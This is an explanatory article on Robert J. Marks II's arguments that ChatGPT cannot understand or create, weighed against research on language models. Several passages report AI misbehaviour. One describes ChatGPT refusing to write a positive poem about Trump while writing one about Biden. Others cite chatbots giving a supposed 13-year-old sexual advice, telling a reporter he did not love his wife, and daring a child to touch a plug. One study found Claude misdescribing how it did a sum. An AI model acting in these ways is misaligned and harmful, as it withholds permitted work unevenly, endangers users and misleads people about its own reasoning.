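# Robert J. Marks II on ChatGPT and large language models

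## Who is Robert J. Marks, and what had he argued before ChatGPT?

Robert J. Marks II (born 1950) is an American electrical engineer, a Distinguished Professor at Baylor University in Texas, and a critic of the idea that computers will one day match the human mind. He has written and spoken often about ChatGPT since OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022. He finds it impressive and useful, but he argues that neither it nor any successor can understand or create anything, because no computer program can. He set out his reasons in *Non-Computable You*, a book for general readers published in 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

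Marks came to the subject as a builder of neural networks. A neural network is software made of many simple connected units; a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs fit a set of examples. *Baylor Professor Recognized as Pioneer in Neural Networks* (Brooks, 2007) reported that Marks had worked in the field for more than twenty years when a major conference honoured him as a pioneer. His best-known application, a mundane but successful one, predicts how much electricity a power company's customers will use the next day. At Puget Power in Seattle, an employee named Lloyd used to estimate this from the day of the week, the temperature and the weather forecast. In 1991 Marks and colleagues at the University of Washington trained a network on the company's records to do the same job. Six years later, according to the book, thirty-two major North American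 utilities were using neural networks.

Marks was a central figure in the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the main professional body in his field. According to the curriculum vitae he sent to the IEEE (Marks, 2026), he was the first president of its Neural Networks Council and, from 1992 to 1997, editor-in-chief of *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks*, a leading journal on the technology from which ChatGPT descends.

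Marks also directs the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which belongs to the Discovery Institute, a conservative think tank in Seattle. In AI and Faith's *Talking with Robert Marks*, an interview from before the book, he says that the center began in 2018 and that the mathematician William Dembski paid for its start. The Walter Bradley Center's *About the Center* gives its mission as exploring AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". The Discovery Institute is best known for promoting intelligent design, the claim that an intelligent cause explains features of living things better than unguided evolution does. Biologists reject this claim. Marks has also written about intelligent design, partly with Dembski.

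The center publishes Mind Matters, a news site and podcast where much of Marks's commentary on ChatGPT has appeared. According to its *About* page, Marks hosts the podcast and the science journalist Denyse O'Leary edits the articles. Much of what the site publishes about AI is therefore by other people, even when they agree with him.

### How a large language model works

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. In the first stage of training, developers feed it enormous amounts of existing text, in which the actual next token is always known. When the network gives that token too low a probability, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to raise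 that probability. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

The program writes by picking a token according to the probabilities, adding it to the text, and computing new probabilities from the longer text. The choice usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers.

A network with only this training continues text, so it may follow a question with five more questions instead of an answer, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further. For ChatGPT, OpenAI had people write good replies to sample requests and trained the model on those. It then had people rank several of the model's own replies and trained a second network to predict the rankings. OpenAI used the second network's scores as a reward to strengthen whatever tendencies in the model led to high-scoring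 replies, a technique called reinforcement learning.

Since about 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning on a large scale with problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model writes a long attempt, the checker tests the result, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, which nobody needs to have written down before. "It predicts the next word" still describes how a current model produces text, but it describes only part of how the model was trained to produce it.

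The GPT-3 of 2020 had been through only the first stage. Marks judges this model on pages 60 to 66 of the book, after looking at its predecessor, GPT-2. He describes it as software that crunches the statistics of how words relate, and adds, "There is no attempt in the model to give meaning to the words." In one of his examples, the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 six times who the president of the United States was and got six useless answers, including "Lincoln". In another, the *Guardian* ran an article supposedly written by a robot, then admitted under the text that its editors had spliced it together from the best parts of eight outputs. In a third, a two-page screenplay by GPT-3, a woman invites a caller in for dinner and shortly afterwards announces that she is a drug dealer and shoots him.

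Marks concedes that GPT-3 can write passable short Twitter posts, and suspects that it could help a screenwriter who needs a plot twist. The examples are weak evidence about language models in general, because they are a handful of anecdotes about a model without the later training. But the book's main argument doesn't depend on them. It is meant to hold for every computer, however well it writes, and it starts from a theorem of the 1930s.

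### Algorithms and the halting problem

An algorithm is a step-by-step set of instructions for doing a task, such as a cake recipe or directions to somebody's house. The instructions may involve chance, like rolling dice in Monopoly, but they must specify exactly what to do at each step. Marks borrows a counterexample from the software developer Alex Altair. The scientific method resembles an algorithm but isn't one, because the step "form a hypothesis" doesn't specify how to form it.

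A problem is non-computable if no single algorithm solves it correctly for every input, however much time and memory the computer has. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that such a problem exists, and it concerns programs themselves.

Some programs eventually stop, while others run forever. A program that only prints "Hello World" will stop, but one that follows the instructions on a shampoo bottle (lather, rinse, repeat) never will. With complicated programs it can be very hard to tell, and running one gives an answer only if it stops. A program still running after a year might run forever, or it might stop five seconds later. The halting problem is to find an algorithm that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly whether that program will ever stop on that input.

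Turing showed that no such algorithm exists. Marks gives a short version of the proof in an endnote on pages 381 and 382. The proof relies on the fact that a program is text, or equivalently a number, and so can be the input to another program or to itself.

1. Suppose that the algorithm exists, and call it H. Given a program p and an input i, H always finishes. It outputs 1 if p stops on i, and 0 if p runs forever on i.
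2. Use H to build a new program, D. Given a program p, D first runs H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text. If H outputs 1, D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs 0, D stops at once. If H is a legitimate program, so is D, which only adds a loop and a stop.
3. Now run D on its own text. In its first step, D uses H to find out whether D stops on D.
4. If H outputs 1, meaning that D stops, then D goes into its endless loop. H was wrong.
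5. If H outputs 0, meaning that D runs forever, then D stops at once. H was wrong again.

H has only two possible outputs, and either one would be wrong about D. This contradicts the assumption that H is always right, so H cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still settle particular cases, and anyone can settle the Hello World program. The book's example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, as 100 is the sum of 97 and 3. A beginner could write a program that tests the even numbers in order and stops at the first failure. That program stops if the conjecture is false and runs forever if it is true, so H, if it existed, would settle the conjecture. By the time Marks wrote, researchers had checked even numbers up to four billion billion without finding a failure, and nobody had found a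 proof. H is not available, but Marks allows on page 268 that somebody may still find a proof by other means.

Many other questions about programs are also non-computable. In the early 1950s the mathematician Henry Rice generalized Turing's result to any non-trivial question about what a program will do, such as whether it will ever print the number three. If we add a line to the Goldbach program, which prints nothing, so that it prints a three just before it stops, it will print a three if and only if it halts. The same change works on other programs, so a method for answering the printing question in every case would also solve the halting problem.

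None of this depends on the kind of computer. Turing reasoned about an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a table of rules. In Marks's example, the machine is in state 22 and finds a one on the tape. It replaces the one with a zero, moves a step to the left and goes into state 15. The device is extremely slow, but according to the Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, it can carry out any computation, given enough time and tape. A supercomputer is faster but can't compute anything that the tape machine can't. Marks adds in an endnote that the thesis covers quantum computers and programs that use random numbers. It also covers language models, since training and running one both consist of a very long series of arithmetical steps.

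### The argument of *Non-Computable You*

From here Marks goes on to people. The argument is spread over the book, but it comes to a short chain:

1. Some problems are non-computable. The halting problem is the proven case, on pages 256 to 258.
2. Computers can only run algorithms, so whatever is not algorithmic is beyond them. Marks says so on pages 17 and 18, and on pages 254 and 255 he uses the Church–Turing thesis to extend the limit to all present-day computers and to AI.
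3. Feeling, understanding and creativity are not algorithmic. He deals with feeling on pages 18 and 19, understanding on pages 19 and 29, and creativity on page 46.
4. So no computer will ever have them. This conclusion stands on page 19, and again in the last chapter, on pages 350, 353 and 354.

The theorem supplies the first step, and Marks supports the third by arguing separately about each human trait. To make his case about feeling, he asks the reader to bite into a lemon and then convey the experience to a man born without taste or smell. The reader can describe the chemistry of the juice and the mechanics of the bite, but the man still won't experience the taste. Marks argues that if nobody can put the experience into instructions, nobody can write software that has it. He makes a similar point about the pain he felt when a doctor set his broken wrist, which he says a program could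 describe but not duplicate.

Marks bases his argument about understanding on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by matching symbols that mean nothing to him. He treats creativity as non-algorithmic "by definition", and uses a proposed test of machine creativity, the Lovelace test, to define what would count as a counterexample. A creative person may well produce an algorithm, such as Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, which anyone can use to calculate. But in Marks's account, there is no algorithm for discovering the law.

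Marks concludes that AI will never design better AI that in turn designs better AI, up to a superintelligence, because writing really new software takes creativity. He also rejects the hope that consciousness will emerge once programs become complex enough, and compares it to a boy digging through a heap of manure because he believes there must be a pony in it. On page 16, he says AI will never replace attorneys, physicians, military strategists and design engineers.

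Marks accepts that machines may imitate love or compassion well enough to fool people, but he denies that they would actually have these traits. He also does not list common sense as non-computable. The AI of the time struggled with headlines like "Kids Make Nutritious Snacks", which any human reader understands to mean that the children are doing the cooking. On page 29 Marks calls common sense a problem that "may be algorithmic", and on page 38 he leaves open how well machines will be able to simulate it. However well they do, he says, they won't understand what they are doing.

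Marks therefore means his thesis as a strict claim of impossibility. In the summary of his standard lecture, he sets the limits of AI alongside the impossibility of trisecting an angle with compass and straightedge. If the comparison holds, better technology will not remove those limits, just as a better compass would not make trisection possible. He also credits the physicist Roger Penrose there as a major influence.

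Marks's *Non-Computable You* was first published in June 2022 according to its copyright page, or July according to his own list of publications. ChatGPT came out on 30 November of that year. By then Marks had considered GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had already worked out his theory of what no computer would ever do, which he applies in his commentary on ChatGPT.

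## Why does Marks say that ChatGPT neither understands nor creates?

Marks argues that a chatbot handles the form of language without its meaning, and that anything original in its writing came from people. Speaking with his fellow engineer Eric Holloway in Mind Matters' *AI Language Models* (2025), he said that chatbots work by "syntax and not semantics". He also warned against basing the argument on ChatGPT's flaws, since developers will probably fix them. His argument is therefore meant to apply even to a chatbot that never makes a mistake.

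### Why he thinks appearances mislead

Marks told Fortune (2023) that "seductive optics" make systems like ChatGPT seem more intelligent than they are, and compared the excitement to the hype around the Perceptron, a simple neural network of the 1950s. The toaster comparison dates from a February 2025 interview with Bart van den Dikkenberg for the Dutch newspaper *Reformatorisch Dagblad*. Marks gives the headline in English as "AI chatbot understands as much as toaster".

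Marks had already quoted a toaster comparison in Mind Matters' *What Did the Computer Learn in the Chinese Room?* (2019). In it, the columnist David Gelernter wrote that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, played chess for the same reason that a toaster toasts, and that it wasn't happy when it won. Gelernter's point is about feelings. A toaster also contains nothing that stands for bread, but researchers can separately investigate whether a chatbot contains anything that stands for what it writes about.

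In November 2022, about three weeks before ChatGPT's release, Marks debated Blake Lemoine at COSM, a technology conference that the Bradley Center sponsors. Google had fired Lemoine that year after he leaked a conversation with its chatbot LaMDA, which he believed might be sentient. According to Casey Luskin's *Experts at COSM Debate Whether Chatbot was Sentient* (Mind Matters, 2022), Marks showed the audience photographs of four people beside four computer-generated faces. They were hard to tell apart, but only the photographs showed real people, who had once been children and who loved and hoped. Marks used the faces to argue that the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if its conversation passes for a human's, relies on appearances.

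Lemoine replied that nobody programs these chatbots to say particular things. He compared their training data to a person's experiences and their networks to the ones in our brains. The second comparison is loose, but Marks's example of the faces doesn't settle the matter either, because a long conversation with follow-up questions is much harder to fake than a picture.

The two men stayed on good terms, and Marks had Lemoine on his podcast in March 2023. Two months later Marks (2023), in *The Age of Improving Giant AI Models Like ChatGPT is Over*, listed Lemoine's claim as hyperbole, next to an estimate by the philosopher David Chalmers of a 20% chance of sentience within ten years. (Chalmers was talking about successors with added senses and memory, and thought the models of the day were probably not conscious.)

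On 14 February 2023, Marks appeared on the Canadian television programme *The Agenda*, in an episode called "Is ChatGPT Conscious?", with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the physicist Max Tegmark. In *The Debate over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and David Krakauer (2023) cited a 2022 survey of 480 language-technology researchers. Of these, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some non-trivial sense, while 49% shared Marks's view that it never could.

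### The Chinese Room

Marks gives his main reason in an article of spring 2023, Salvo's *Cannot Compute*, where he retells John Searle's thought experiment like this:

1. A man who can't read Chinese sits in a room full of filing cabinets. They hold billions of questions in Chinese, each with its answer.
2. Somebody outside slips a question through a slot in the door.
3. The man searches the cabinets for a sheet whose writing exactly matches the question.
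4. He copies out the answer on that sheet and passes it back through the slot.
5. The people outside conclude that he is fluent, but he has understood nothing.

Marks says computers are in the man's position. His example is Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011. He considers it a Chinese Room with Wikipedia in place of the cabinets. Holloway similarly calls ChatGPT "a huge library of just lookup tables".

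This is wrong as a description of ChatGPT. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^94 possible twenty-token questions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even if only a tiny fraction of them make sense, 175 billion weights could not store an answer to each. A language model has to compute its replies to questions that nobody has asked before.

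This objection doesn't apply to Searle's own version, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), because the man in it has a rulebook for manipulating symbols instead of a stock of finished answers. A person could in principle work through GPT-3's arithmetic by hand. At one multiplication per second, each token would take him about 5,500 years, and he still wouldn't know what the text was about.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say this doesn't follow, because the process he is running might understand Chinese even though he can't find any such understanding in himself.

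Others propose connecting the room to a camera and a robot's body to link its symbols to things. Searle replied that the camera only sends in more symbols. The debate has never got much further because each side relies on an intuition about a system nobody has seen.

Searle also assumes that the answers are perfect. His argument therefore allows that a program could say everything a Chinese speaker would say, and it gives no reason to expect ChatGPT to fail at any task.

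### What researchers find inside the models

The journalist Robert Wright told the AI critic Gary Marcus on Nonzero (2024) that the Chinese Room argument is dead, and the two then argued about whether a language model's internal representations map onto the real world. There is now a fair amount of evidence on that question.

Wes Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of tens of thousands of places through Llama 2, a family of models that Meta trained on text. They recorded the activity inside the network and fitted a simple formula to convert it into latitude and longitude. In the largest model, the formula accounted for about 90% of the variation in position among places left out of the fitting. The network therefore contains something like a map, although this experiment doesn't show that the model uses it.

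To find out what a model uses to reach an answer, researchers have to interfere with it. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a more readable approximation of Claude 3.5 Haiku from "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognizable concept. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active, and the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". A stored answer to the question about Dallas would not have changed in this way.

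They also had the model write a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". The model still produced one token at a time, but it had chosen an ending in advance and wrote the line to reach it.

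A third case partly supports Marks and partly counts against him. In *Why Computers Will Never Understand What They are Doing* (Mind Matters, 2022), Marks says that a computer adds 12 and 13 without understanding the numbers. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude has a real method for adding 36 and 59, using one path for the rough size of the sum and another, at the same time, for its last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude incorrectly said it had carried the one, the method taught in school.

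Marks also quotes Roger Penrose's remark that no computer "has any awareness of what it does". Lindsey (2025) tested a narrow version of this claim in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded the network activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to the network during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, noticed the injected thought and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, although the concept appeared nowhere in the conversation. Lindsey does not take this as evidence of conscious experience.

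Other results support Marks's view. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network of the same general type as ChatGPT's on simulated planetary orbits. The network predicted the planets' movements well, but it had not learned Newton's law of gravitation. When the researchers trained it further to output the forces on the planets, the results fitted no sensible law, and the law they came closest to changed with the sample of solar systems.

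Interpretability researchers usually use "understanding" in a functional sense, in which a system understands Dallas to the extent that it has internal states that track facts about Dallas and uses them correctly in new situations. By this standard, current models understand a good deal, though unevenly. Marks uses the word to mean that there is somebody for whom the words mean something. Interpretability experiments can't settle whether that is true of ChatGPT, because he and Searle can call any feature that researchers discover just another symbol. But experiments can test claims about how ChatGPT works, and the evidence is against the claims that it looks up its answers or only tracks how words go together.

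### Plagiarism and Newton's mountain

The phrase "digital plagiarism" was first linked to Marks in headlines. Mind Matters' *Robert Marks on ChatGPT and Digital Plagiarism* is a staff note on a June 2023 panel, where he mostly said that society would have to adapt to ChatGPT and that the copyright issue was formidable. A later Mind Matters headline, "Computer 'Creativity' Is Simply Digital Plagiarism", introduces a remark by the radio host Mark Davis, who had Marks on his show in July 2024.

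By the 2025 podcast, Marks was making the accusation himself. When the host brought up Noam Chomsky's description of chatbots as "high-tech plagiarism", Marks agreed. He pointed to lawsuits by the *New York Times*, the Authors Guild and Getty Images, and to an image generator that produced Nintendo's Mario when asked for an Italian video game character.

Language models certainly copy some text. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, gave models short passages from books and calculated how likely they were to continue word for word. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure was 0.13%. "Plagiarism" fairly describes the first case, but not what the model does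 most of the time.

More broadly, Marks compares chatbots to the giants on whose shoulders Newton said he stood to see further, or to a mountain of human knowledge that is now very easy to climb. He grants that AI may come to hold all of that knowledge, but says any new idea comes from the person standing on top. He also points out that a perfect replica of the *Mona Lisa* would sell for less than the original, because buyers care about the connection to Leonardo. But this makes the value of a work depend on who made it, and by that standard no machine could be creative, whatever it produced.

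### The Lovelace test

Marks does offer a test that judges output. It is named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything. Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him. In *Artificial Intelligence Is No More Creative Than a Pencil*, Marks (2022) answers that a machine can easily surprise people without being creative. A program that searches many solutions may find an unexpected one, but he credits the programmer who chose which solutions to search.

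This works for a program that tries a few thousand antenna designs, but it works badly for a language model, which selects from all possible sequences of tokens. Those sequences include every unwritten novel, and choosing the set of all sequences takes no creativity.

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, defined their alternative to Turing's test as follows. A program passes if:

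1. it produces some output;
2. the output is not a hardware fluke, but comes from a process that the program can repeat;
3. the designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the program produced it.

In the Salvo article, Marks says that the performance must be beyond the explanation of "its programmer or another expert programmer". This version drops the second condition and no longer requires the other expert to know what the designer knew, so it is easier to pass. At COSM he asked instead whether the computer does something "beyond the intent of the programmer". That is a different test, because a programmer can easily explain most bugs afterwards without having intended them, and she may intend a result that she can't explain at all.

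Whether AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, counts as creative depends heavily on how creativity is defined. Marks concedes that one of its moves baffled experts and proved clever, but he denies that it was creative, because AlphaGo "had been trained to play Go and that's what it did". This explains why AlphaGo was playing Go, but not why it made that move. He adds that AlphaGo couldn't tell anyone how to play Go, or even what time it was. That part of his argument doesn't apply to ChatGPT, which had been out for months when the article appeared and can explain how to play Go.

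The original test has a more basic problem when applied to neural networks. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, even though they work at the company that built the model. If that is what "explain" means, Claude passes the Lovelace test most of the time, even when its replies are dull. Oddly, a poem would also stop being creative once somebody worked out how the network had written it.

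If describing the training and the arithmetic counts as explaining the output, as a defender could say, then no machine can pass the test. Mark Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, noted that anyone able to build the program could explain its output, given enough time. Either way, the test measures how much people know about a machine, which is a poor guide to whether the machine is creative.

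### AI inbreeding

In November 2023, Marks went on Michael Medved's radio show for a segment called "AI Inbreeding Produces Artificial Idiocy". It was about model collapse, which is what happens when developers train models on the output of other models. In the 2025 podcast, Holloway cites model collapse as proof that AI cannot be creative, and Marks agrees. Holloway says that human writers improve by reading and practising, while models that learn from other models can only get worse.

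For example, suppose that one in every 100 texts mentions a rare bird. A model learns from 100 texts and writes 100 new ones, mentioning the bird at the rate it found. Each later model learns only from the texts written by the one before it. The chance that the first batch doesn't mention the bird is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%, and if that happens, no later model will mention it either. The chance that the bird has vanished rises to 53% by the second batch and over 80% by the tenth. Other rare things disappear in the same way, while common ones survive.

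Ilia Shumailov and colleagues observed this in real models in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole collection, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original articles in each round, the damage was minor.

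Developers normally keep the human text, so the original text about the bird in the example would stay in the training data. This changes the result a great deal. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested both replacing the old data and adding to it. In a simple mathematical case, replacing the data multiplies the error by 100 after 100 generations, but if the old data stay in, the error never exceeds 1.64 times its original size. Experiments with language models showed the same pattern.

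Synthetic text can even help training. Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained over a thousand models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). They found that, with large amounts of data, models trained on one-third machine-rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. But *Strong Model Collapse* (Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) showed that in some settings even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

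Holloway's claim that models always get worse when they learn from their own output is false as it stands, because it ignores the effect of selecting the good output. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had trained a model on the model's own attempts at problems, using a program to check the final answers. The model's score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, without any worked solutions by people at that stage. The model improved because the checker separated its good attempts from its bad ones. Human writers improve in much the same way, by finding out what works, and a writer who read only his own unedited drafts might well get worse too.

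## What do the mistakes he found in ChatGPT show?

Marks warns against basing the case against AI on ChatGPT's flaws, but he has published many of them. The fullest list is in Marks (2023), *From Political Bias To Outlandish Dares, Here's Why Robots Cannot Replace Us*, a March 2023 opinion piece for the Daily Caller, a conservative American news site.

Most of Marks's examples come from other people. Snapchat's chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, advised a user posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to make her first time with a 31-year-old man special. Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* reporter that he didn't love his wife. Marks also includes Amazon's Alexa, which dared a ten-year-old to touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a plug, and a Google app that labelled photographs of some black people as gorillas. Neither was a language model, so these two examples don't support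 his explanation that language models go wrong because they handle only the arrangement of words.

Marks himself tested ChatGPT for political bias. It refused to write a positive poem about Donald Trump, but when he asked for a negative one, it wrote four lines that began with "a face like a moldy orange". The same thing happened with Ted Cruz, but ChatGPT readily wrote a positive poem about Joe Biden. Marks concludes that the chatbot "appears groomed to be politically liberal".

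Praising one politician and refusing to praise another is unequal treatment, whatever causes it. But Marks reports only one reply to each request, and replies vary by chance. He also reports no request for a negative poem about Biden. If ChatGPT would have insulted Biden too, the bias was only in whom it would praise. The test also can't identify the cause. Marks suspects the trainers' instructions, but a slant could also come from text on the web or from the preferences of the people who ranked the replies.

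In the same article he calls language models "incredible for what they do right" and says he has used ChatGPT many times. His advice is "user beware". He told Fox News, more strongly, that chatbots "don't tell the truth" and that ChatGPT itself warns users not to trust its facts. The notice's actual wording was that ChatGPT "may occasionally generate incorrect information". How far to trust a chatbot depends on how often it is wrong, and we can't work that out from a list of bad answers.

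### Hippos, teeth and elephants

Marks published two small experiments of his own in 2024. In March he tested whether GPT-4 could leave things out of a picture, and reported the results in *Pink Dancing Hippos* at Mind Matters. He asked for Times Square at night with no pink dancing hippos on the street or on billboards. The picture contained a pink hippo, though he grants that it might not have been dancing. He then asked for a red Ferrari driven by a young lady with no teeth, and added in capitals that there should be no teeth and no elephants. In the resulting picture, both the lady and the car had teeth, and there were four elephants.

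At the time, GPT-4 wrote a description of each picture, and DALL-E 3, a separate image generator, drew it. Such generators learn from captioned pictures, and captions rarely mention what is absent, so the word "elephant" in a description tends to produce an elephant. GPT-4 may have understood the request, in the functional sense, but made the mistake of passing on the words "no elephants". The description it sent would help to show which system was at fault, but Marks did not publish it.

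He opens the article by admitting that he too thinks of a pink dancing hippo when somebody tells him not to. Psychologists call this ironic rebound. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for it in nine open language models. They gave each model a topic and an instruction not to mention a certain word, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They then compared the probability of the forbidden word as the next token with its probability after the longest texts, when the instruction should have worn off.

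In most of the models, the forbidden word became more likely just after the instruction, and text related to the topic made this rebound stronger. But GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, showed almost no rebound, or even the reverse. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model of about the same size, showed the rebound, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

Part of the effect in this experiment may come from merely mentioning a word rather than negating it, because the neutral prompts left out the whole instruction, including the forbidden word. A raised probability also doesn't mean that the model will write the word. Still, Mann and colleagues traced at least 80% of the rebound to about 15 to 20 of a model's more than 1,000 attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens affect the next one. That makes the fault look repairable, and Marks also says OpenAI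 can "absolutely" fix it.

### Counting boxes and flasks

The other experiment, from June 2024, began with a puzzle that Marks had to solve to get into ChatGPT. Websites use such puzzles to keep out automated programs. In *Marvin Minsky Asks*, Marks (2024) recalls that Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, complained that neural networks couldn't learn to count the objects in a picture. Marks reasoned that if GPT-4o could count, it could solve the puzzle.

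He numbered the five images in the puzzle and asked GPT-4o which one solved it. The answer was the image with exactly three objects, but GPT-4o picked that one and two others. He then gave it a second puzzle with six images, where the right one showed four flasks, two of them partly hidden behind another. GPT-4o said that no image was right.

| Puzzle | Image | Actual number | GPT-4o's number |
|---|---|---|---|
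| Find three objects | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Find four flasks | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Marks graded each image and gave GPT-4o three out of five, then three out of six. He concludes that it "can't count". It counted badly, but four of its five mistakes were off by only one. A program guessing at random from zero to four would get six or more of the eleven right only about 1% of the time. GPT-4o seems to have had some ability to count, but it wasn't reliable enough to solve the puzzles.

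Marks's test can't show much more than that. He ran each puzzle once, with one wording, and didn't have anyone else try them. People fail these puzzles too, especially when one object hides another. The puzzles are also an unusual sample, because website owners choose them to be hard for software. And Marks asked which image "solves the puzzle", so GPT-4o had to work out the task as well as count.

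Later research found a more systematic problem. For *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to a logo like Adidas's or an extra leg to an animal. Leading models of the time could say how many stripes or legs were normal, but they counted correctly in only about 17% of the altered pictures, mostly giving the normal number instead. Those models date from the first half of 2025, so the results don't measure the newest ones, but they are much better evidence of a weakness in visual counting than two puzzles are.

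Marks's diagnosis is modest. He thinks that neural networks by themselves may never count, but that developers could add a counting module, just as Google switches to a calculator when somebody types in a sum. "Limitations on neural networks are not necessarily a limitation on AI," he writes. (He adds that it takes a human to spot the limitation and design the module.)

If he is right about the module, the test is no evidence for his non-computability thesis. Counting is computable because a program can start at zero, go through the objects, and add one for each. Finding the objects in a picture is harder, but a module that does it is also a program. A module that leaves elephants out of a picture would be a program too, so neither of Marks's experiments involves a non-computable task.

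### Why models still invent facts

Hallucination is a better candidate for a permanent flaw because it has persisted through several generations of models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, proposed an explanation with two parts, one for each stage of training.

In the first stage, a model learns patterns in text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. But a model can't work out an obscure person's birthday from patterns, and it has little chance of learning the date if it appears only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues proved that if a model always answers, its error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

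The later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. But most tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so a developer who wants high scores ends up with a model that guesses.

OpenAI reported that on a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini was right 24% of the time and wrong 75% of the time, and almost never declined to answer. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, was right 22% of the time and wrong only 26%, because it declined to answer the rest. The usual scoring counts only correct answers, so it ranks the older model slightly higher, although that model gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

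One remedy is to take off points for mistakes. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, a model that is right with probability *p* averages *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points per answer, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. Below that, it scores higher by answering "I don't know."

This explanation supports Marks's advice to check what a chatbot says, but not his thesis. Kalai and colleagues point out that it is easy to write a program that never hallucinates, by giving it a fixed list of questions and answers and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be useless for most purposes, but it shows that avoiding falsehood is computable. It is harder to avoid falsehood while answering a wide range of questions.

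### More complexity, more ways to fail

Marks has a general argument for expecting mistakes, which is older than ChatGPT and separate from the halting problem. It comes from *Exponential Contingency Explosion*, a 2022 paper he wrote with Samuel Haug, then at Baylor, and William Dembski. They measure a system's complexity by how many sensors it has and how many conditions it has to work in, and they call each combination of these a contingency.

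Their example is a washing machine with two sensors. One reads the load as light or heavy, and the other reads the water as mild or dirty, which makes four contingencies. A design may succeed or fail in each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible patterns of success and failure, and only one is success in all four. In general, *n* such sensors give 2^*n* contingencies and 2^(2^*n*) patterns.

| Sensors | Contingencies | Patterns of success and failure | Contingencies if each sensor works separately |
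|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 6 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 6.7 × 10^315,652 | 40 |

Outside conditions multiply the number of contingencies again. With five sensors and five outside conditions, each with five possible values, there are 5^10, or nearly ten million, contingencies, which is too many for anyone to test one by one.

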